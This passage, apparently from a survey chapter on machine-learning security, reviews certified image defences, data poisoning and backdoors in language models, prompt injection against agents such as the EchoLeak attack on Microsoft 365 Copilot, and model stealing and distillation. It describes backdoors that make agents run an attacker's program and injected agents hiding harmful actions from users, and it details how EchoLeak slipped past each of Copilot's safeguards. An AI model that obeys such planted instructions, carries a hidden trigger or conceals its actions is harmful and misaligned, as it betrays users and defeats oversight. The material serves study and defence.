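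### Defences with a certificate

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, even if the change comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet. The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Moving the original image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old cloud and the new one overlap so much that the share of votes can change only by a limited amount. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading answer wins at least a fraction $p$ of the votes (more than half), that answer cannot change within the radius

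$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 97.7% of the votes, $R$ is 0.5. The radius is a Euclidean distance: square the change to every pixel value, add up the squares and take the root.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5. That radius is small because an ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has about 150,000 values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by a third of one brightness level. In the usual ImageNet benchmark, an attacker can change every value by four levels, twelve times as much.

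Each certificate also required about 100,000 noisy copies of the image, and because the vote is a sample, the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. The noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 67%, from about 76% for an ordinary network of the same design. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

Other methods calculate guaranteed bounds on a network's output layer by layer, with no sampling. RobustBench lists one such model for CIFAR-10. Its developers proved that 32.24% of its answers are correct and that no permitted change to the image can alter them. The best known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true accuracy under attack lies between those two figures. For every other model on the list, attacks give only an upper limit. However, this model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images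 correctly.

### How good the best defences are

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | Under attack, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Layer-by-layer certification, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% (32.24% proved) |
| Best on RobustBench, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading model is a very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained adversarially with 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of image but 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% of attacked ones.

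Progress has come mostly from applying Madry and colleagues' idea with more data and larger networks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that accuracy under this approach would level off at around 90% on CIFAR-10. In a small test, they found that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer clearly match their labels. If that is right, the remaining gap is about 16 points, rather than the 26 implied by the table.

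Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images by more than the table suggests. The table's best defended model is only about one point behind the undefended one, but that undefended model is small and old. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust averaged 93.65% on unaltered images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the figures were 77.94% and 91%. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, the adversarially trained models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

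Bunzel's survey names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse is the leading network with an added operation that partly hides the gradient. An adaptive attack that accounts for this had already lowered the figure to 73.10% on RobustBench, slightly below the score of the network without the operation.

### Automated attacks on defences

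Testing a defence properly takes skilled people, and there are far more defences than people willing to break them. AutoAdvExBench measures whether language-model agents could do this work. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the usual limits. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls to less than half its normal level. The benchmark includes 51 defence implementations from real research papers and 24 that experts rewrote as exercises for students.

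In the March 2025 version, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences, for at most a few dollars each. It ran 31 of the 51 correctly, obtained a gradient for 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack work on 11. It therefore failed on most of them because of messy code, before any real attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of one software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version did not have. No agent worked out how to repair a gradient that was useless for an attack, which is the central skill in the human attacks described above.

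The final version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), raised the best single result on real defences to 30%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. All the agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. The models date from the first half of 2025, and agents have become much better at programming since, so 37% is best read as a lower limit.

In 2026, researchers went on to use agents to invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though the agents did significantly worse without those methods to build on. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) reports a similar result for attacks on the privacy of training data. Neither paper tests image defences, but proposing attacks, running them and keeping what works should be a good way to test them, because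 a program can immediately check whether an altered image fools the model.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in "pockets", small and improbable regions that random sampling would almost never hit. This fits the failure of random noise to cause wrong answers, but it fits less well with later findings. If the pockets were tiny and scattered, a single crude step along the gradient should usually miss them, and two separately trained networks should have them in different places.

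The linear explanation accounts for both facts, and Szegedy and colleagues' measurements support it. An average change of 0.062 was enough to make a plain linear classifier for digits get everything wrong, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for their two neural networks, so a model can be fragile without being deep or complex. But linearity can't be the whole cause, because the most robust models on RobustBench come from the same family of networks as the undefended model that scores 0%, and only their training differs.

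*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) explains adversarial examples by properties of the data rather than the model. It proposes that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label. Ordinary training uses any pattern that helps, so an attacker can exploit the faint ones by altering them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. For example, a dog that the network classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63% of unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%, so it could only have learned to do this from the faint patterns.

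This is the strongest experiment on the question, and it explains transfer, because networks trained on similar images will pick up the same patterns. It doesn't show that all adversarial examples arise this way. Nakkiran replied the same year with altered images that fool a network but are useless for training a new one, so some adversarial examples seem to be plain errors.

Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that learning to be robust takes more data than learning to be accurate, and they proved this for a simple statistical model. Leaderboard results give their argument some support. One network design's accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 67.3% between 2019 and 2023 as developers added 20 million synthetic images, although training methods also improved over that period. The argument is compatible with the faint-pattern account, in which a robust model cannot use some of the evidence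 that an ordinary one uses. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) surveys the earlier conjectures, and no single explanation has won general agreement.

### Do real attackers need invisible changes?

Gilmer and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), accepted the experiments but questioned their relevance. They looked for a realistic situation in which an attacker would have to keep every change imperceptible, and found no convincing one. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or choose a different picture, and nobody will compare the result with an original. The simplest attack is to submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong.

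NVIDIA's engineers also point out that real attackers rarely control every pixel and often have no need to hide. Research therefore moved towards printed patches, which cover only a small area but can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes.

The usual reply is that a secure model must resist tiny changes, even if that isn't enough to make it secure. An attacker who can alter an image in any way can also make a tiny change, so a model that fails against tiny changes also fails against unrestricted ones. A precise limit such as 8/255 also lets researchers prove theorems and discover that a defence has failed, which a vague rule like "any image a person would still recognise" does not. The record of broken defences suggests that researchers needed at least that much rigour.

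The argument is sound for attackers who can edit the file, but it is weaker for the stop sign, because an attacker with stickers cannot change each pixel by a chosen amount. Robustness to one kind of small change also gives limited protection against other kinds. *Auto-ART* tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models using several measures of the size of a change and found a worst-case gap in robustness that averaged 23.5 percentage points.

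Bunzel also found that the best defended model on CIFAR-10 gets 6.3% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. An attacker who simply submits unaltered photographs would find an error about twelve times as often in the defended model.

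## Language models: text planted in training data and in what they read

An attacker can sometimes influence a language model just by publishing text, either where developers will collect it for training (poisoning) or where the finished model will read it (prompt injection). Fooling an image classifier, by contrast, requires access to the picture or to the object in front of the camera.

### Buying part of a training set

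Most research on poisoning had assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described one way an outsider could make such changes, using the large collections of captioned images that developers use to train image models. LAION-400M consists of 408 million captions, each with the web address of an image. It leaves out the images themselves because storing and republishing them would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who trains on the collection has to download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the list came out. By then, some site owners have let their domain names expire. Whoever buys such a domain can choose which image appears at the old address, while the caption in the list stays the same.

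Expired domains had hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 images. To check that people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought some of the domains, returned an error instead of an image, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads of the ten datasets they studied, and they could have poisoned every download. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

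Wikipedia has a different weakness. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider can predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

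Both weaknesses have partial remedies. The publisher of an image list can include a hash, or fingerprint, of each file so that the downloading program can reject any file that has changed. Six of the datasets now include hashes. But websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly, so a strict check would discard most of the usable data. Wikipedia could delay each snapshot by a day and apply its volunteers' corrections before release. Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors.

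### The 250-document backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the share of training data an attacker poisons hardly matters to whether the attack works. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Until recently, researchers had expressed the amount of poison an attack needed as a share of the training data, which was reassuring for the largest models because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

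The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally receive more data, so they trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained versions of the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, the trigger was the word "sudo", which on many computers is a command that lets a user act as administrator. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

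Gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour, and researchers can detect it in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. The increase exceeded 200 in models of every size tested when the training data contained 250 planted documents, but the attack failed with 100.

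The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. By comparison, the attack on the SpamBayes filter needed about 1% of the training messages. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

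The pattern held in other experiments. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and gave it a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

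Nobody has published the same experiment on leading models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the whole process of making an assistant. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest thing a backdoor could do, so the results may not extend to more complex behaviour.

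### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through the later stages of training. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, a small amount of it poisoned. Then, using only clean data, they turned each model into an agent, a model that acts through tools, in this case a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

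They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the largest agent produced the harmful command for 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the rare string. It almost never did so without a trigger, and it scored as well as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tests.

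In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Even if the chance on each attempt were only 2%, almost half of the prompts would count. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a widely used agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

The poison at 0.1% also amounted to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed in the gibberish experiment. A single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string produced a success rate of 1.4%. The 250-document result therefore doesn't carry over directly to a harmful behaviour that has to survive later training. A rate of 1.4% would still be alarming in an agent with access to people's computers.

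Could an attacker get that many documents into the data at all? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined the comment sections of websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from a public crawl of the web and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then inserted test comments into copies of these pages and put the copies through the software that developers use to extract and filter text. The extraction step preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that also passed the filters:

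$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

So about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, and getting 250 documents into the training data would take nearly 200,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's websites, but they proved useless here because crawlers don't capture their contents.

In another experiment they planted a preference with no trigger, such as one for Boeing over Airbus. The preference was clear before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning removed more of it from larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor, whose success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest. The results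 may be compatible, because fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could dilute a general preference, but probably nothing that contradicts a rule about one specific trigger. This explanation is only a guess, since the models also differed in size and training.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish like that in the 250-document experiment but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. False statements in normal prose may therefore be harder to keep out than gibberish. ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes an experiment in which models became more likely to repeat harmful medical errors when medical misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training tokens.

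### Poisoning outside the laboratory

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to poison an image collection. They found one domain that fitted the pattern, and its new owner was only using it to show advertisements. Since then people have openly tried to influence training data. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who publish corrupted material to protest against AI companies. It also describes artists who use the program Nightshade to alter their pictures so that models learn the wrong thing from them. The article adds that companies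 filter their data heavily, which makes a commercial model hard to poison.

Neither case shows that an outsider has planted a backdoor in a commercial language model, but one could go unnoticed, because the poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' experiment looked normal in every test that lacked the trigger. In the Pravda case, a chatbot that cited a web page may have found it through a search while answering, so the propaganda need not have been in the training data.

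### Why instructions and data get mixed up

When an application uses a language model to summarise a web page, it combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page itself, and the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the pieces and train the model to give some pieces priority over others. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples. The model usually ignores instructions planted in the page, but nothing in its design guarantees this.

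Programmers largely solved SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, by sending the command and the data separately. This is hard to do with a language model, partly because people often want the model to act on what it reads. For example, someone may ask an agent to follow the installation steps in a manual or answer the questions in an email, in which case the document contains instructions that the agent should carry out.

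The attacker in a prompt injection is usually a third party who wrote something the model reads, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak confidential information by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack worked.

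The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request to the recipient. The employee did not need to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with relevant internal documents, and all of it went into the model's input. The model followed the planted instructions, picking out sensitive details and putting them in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically requested the image, which sent the address and the details in it to the attacker. The instructions also directed Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer gave no hint of where the image came from.

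Microsoft had several safeguards against this. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections, but it missed instructions that seemed to address a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it failed to remove links written in one particular way. A rule also stopped Copilot from loading images from unknown websites. The researchers bypassed it through one of Microsoft's own services, which was a permitted site and would fetch an outside address on request.

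Only some of these failures involved machine learning. The overlooked link format and the permissive Microsoft service were conventional security flaws, and fixing either would have stopped this version of the attack from working without a click. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer.

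### Injections on the open web

Attackers have begun to experiment with planting instructions for AI systems in web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on two searches of the public web, by Google and by the security company Forcepoint. Many of the planted instructions they found were pranks or harmless requests, such as telling an AI system to write like a bird. Others were meant to obtain passwords for online services, delete the user's files or send a payment. Google's count of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found a sophisticated campaign, and finding a planted instruction on a web page does not prove that any agent obeyed it.

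An injection's effect can also outlast the conversation, because many assistants now store notes for later use. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from Forcepoint in which hidden text on a travel page names a certain company as the official emergency booking service. The assistant saves this as a fact and recommends the company a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. In one academic test, researchers got false records into an agent's memory more than 95% of the time and changed its later behaviour more than 70% of the time, although a later paper pointed out that the conditions were idealised.

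Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that in July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Defences for language models have failed much as earlier defences for image models did. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose search methods with little computing power. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The table shows some of the defences against prompt injection.

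| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

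Fixed attacks from a standard test had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. The detectors failed in the same way as those for images, because one search can find text that fools both the detector and the main model. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they stop careless attackers and take few resources to run.

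Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they did not limit the attackers' computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see the detector's confidence score. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much effort a criminal would need.

Finding the attacks was also harder than it is for images. An attacker can't change a word by 3%, as they can a pixel, so the gradient is a much poorer guide. More than 500 people took part in a competition to break the defences. On a subset of the tasks, the participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Text also has no accepted equivalent of the 8/255 limit for images, so it isn't settled which texts a defence has to withstand.

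Collecting more attacks and training a language model on them protects it much less than adversarial training protects image models, because the process does not produce new attacks as the model changes. It may also make the model more vulnerable. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks can be one attack repeated many times.

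### How leading agents do

The best models resist most injections, but none resists all of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and a marketing email contains planted instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it off the list.

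The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate as participants kept trying. Attacks that worked on the most resistant model also worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. The correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack was weak and could have been due to chance, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

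*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports much higher success rates for injections than the competition did. In what appear to be legal tasks, injections succeeded 66.2% of the time against an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 58.1% against GPT-5.4, 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. These rates aren't comparable with the competition's, which include every participant's failed experiments. In both tests a Claude model resisted injections much better than the other models, but the results have little else in common, and developers have since released newer models.

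It is also unclear how such rates translate into risk. Unlike most real attackers, participants in the competition could see the user's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance to influence the agent. But an attacker can send the same text to thousands of people at almost no cost. If 0.5% of 10,000 emails worked, 50 attacks would succeed.

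### Limiting what a deceived model can do

If no one can make a model ignore every planted instruction, developers can still build the surrounding software so that obeying one does little damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a strict rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. An ordinary program enforces the rule, so it holds however persuasive the text is.

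CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts this into practice with two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the report. The other model extracts the address from the email, but it has no tools and can't add steps to the program. If the email says "also forward all invoices", the agent doesn't forward them, because the program has no step for that.

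The email could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a set of rules before acting. A rule might forbid sending a confidential report to an address that came from an outsider's email unless the user confirms it. Reddy and Gujral recommend similar controls for Copilot. In EchoLeak, a suitable rule would stop an answer based partly on an outsider's email from contacting any outside website.

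This design is less flexible. The first model has to plan the task before the untrusted text is read, so the system struggles with requests like "do whatever Bob asks in his email". Someone also has to write the rules, and users who see too many requests for confirmation may start approving them without looking. The design-patterns paper accepts the loss of flexibility. It considers reliable guarantees unlikely for general-purpose agents built on current language models, and recommends building agents for narrower tasks.

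These designs also assume that the planning model is sound. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the file path that triggered the backdoor was part of the user's own request, which CaMeL treats as trusted. A poisoned planning model could write the harmful command into the program itself. Separating trusted from untrusted text would not help, but checking the command before it runs still could.

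## Copying a model through its query interface

A customer who can only query a model may still be able to copy it, because each answer contains some information about the parameters that produced it. This attack is called model stealing, and it is separate from the extraction of training data.

### Solving for the parameters

As Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed, a customer can copy the simplest models exactly. Take the film-review classifier and keep only two of its features, the number of positive words $x_1$ and the number of negative words $x_2$. The owner hides the weights and the bias but returns the probability $p$ that a review is positive. The customer can undo the squashing function:

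$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in three unknowns, and three queries are enough.

| Positive words | Negative words | Probability returned | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.931 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0074 | −4.9 |

The first query gives the bias, 0.1. Subtracting it from the other two scores gives the weights, 2.5 and −5.0. A model with $d$ features takes $d+1$ queries, so the full classifier with six features would take seven. The inputs can be random, as long as none of the resulting equations follows from the others.

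The number of queries needed to copy a model doesn't depend on how much data the owner collected or how long training took. Tramèr and colleagues copied several of these models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices. They also trained models in their own accounts on commercial services and copied them through the query interface. Copying a model on Amazon's service that predicted people's incomes took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, partly because they first had to work out how Amazon converted the inputs into features.

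An attacker cannot directly solve the equations that a neural network produces, so they use gradient descent to search for parameters that reproduce the network's answers. With 11,125 queries to a small network of 2,225 parameters, this method produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

### Parameters, answers or skill

The copy of the film-review classifier has the same parameters as the original. A thief may settle for a copy that gives the same answers, including the mistakes, whatever its parameters are. A competitor may not want the mistakes and may only need a model that is good at the same tasks. These aims can conflict, because a copy that is right more often than the original must answer some inputs differently.

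Recovering parameters becomes much harder as models grow. Methods for exactly recovering a whole neural network work only on small networks with a simple design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of language models that OpenAI was selling at the time.

### The last layer of a language model

A language model turns the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of parameters, $W$, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The hidden state usually has a few thousand numbers, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens.

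Imagine a model with a hidden state of only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and a vocabulary of five tokens. $W$ then has two columns of five numbers each, $u$ and $v$, and every list of scores has the form

$$a\,u + b\,v$$

If the hidden state has two numbers, then once an attacker has two different lists, every later list is a mixture of those two. With three numbers, this takes three lists. The attacker can therefore find the hidden size by counting how many lists it takes before every new one is a mixture of earlier ones. Rounding errors prevent any list from being an exact mixture, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the new component in each list shrinks to almost nothing. On an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, they found it at 2,047.

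The attacker can nearly recover $W$ itself from the same lists. The lists lie in the plane of its columns, $u$ and $v$, so the attacker learns the plane but can't tell which two directions in it are the columns. A model that scrambled its hidden numbers and unscrambled them in the last layer would give identical answers, so some of this ambiguity is unavoidable.

OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. The researchers used this feature to push a few tokens at a time into the top five, and assembled the full list of scores from many queries.

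"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports an attack on OpenAI's models, carried out with the company's permission. The researchers recovered the last layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, and found that the models' hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that recovering those models' last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI confirmed all the sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the ones for GPT-3.5.

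OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other changes, the researchers had suggested stopping customers from using logit bias and seeing probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the nonlinear layers behind it. But the attack revealed a model's width, which companies had been keeping secret.

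### Distillation campaigns

A competitor can use an existing chatbot to build its own without stealing the chatbot's parameters. It sends the chatbot many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. A Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, describes an openly published example from 2024. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

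In 2026, American companies alleged that Chinese developers were doing this covertly and on a far larger scale. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US Congress on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them and DeepSeek for only 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable training material.

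Anthropic attributed the traffic using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

Lawfare reported that Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts in about six weeks. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The largest figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026. The table gives them as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) and adds daily averages because the figures cover very different periods.

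| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

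These counts come from the accuser, and they measure how many questions the developers asked, not how much their models learned from the answers.

The US government supported the accusations in September with an advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The advisory is careless in places, listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both were released later in 2025.

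The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when Mint published *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when China's state-run *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). But a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson, quoted in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too.

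### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice

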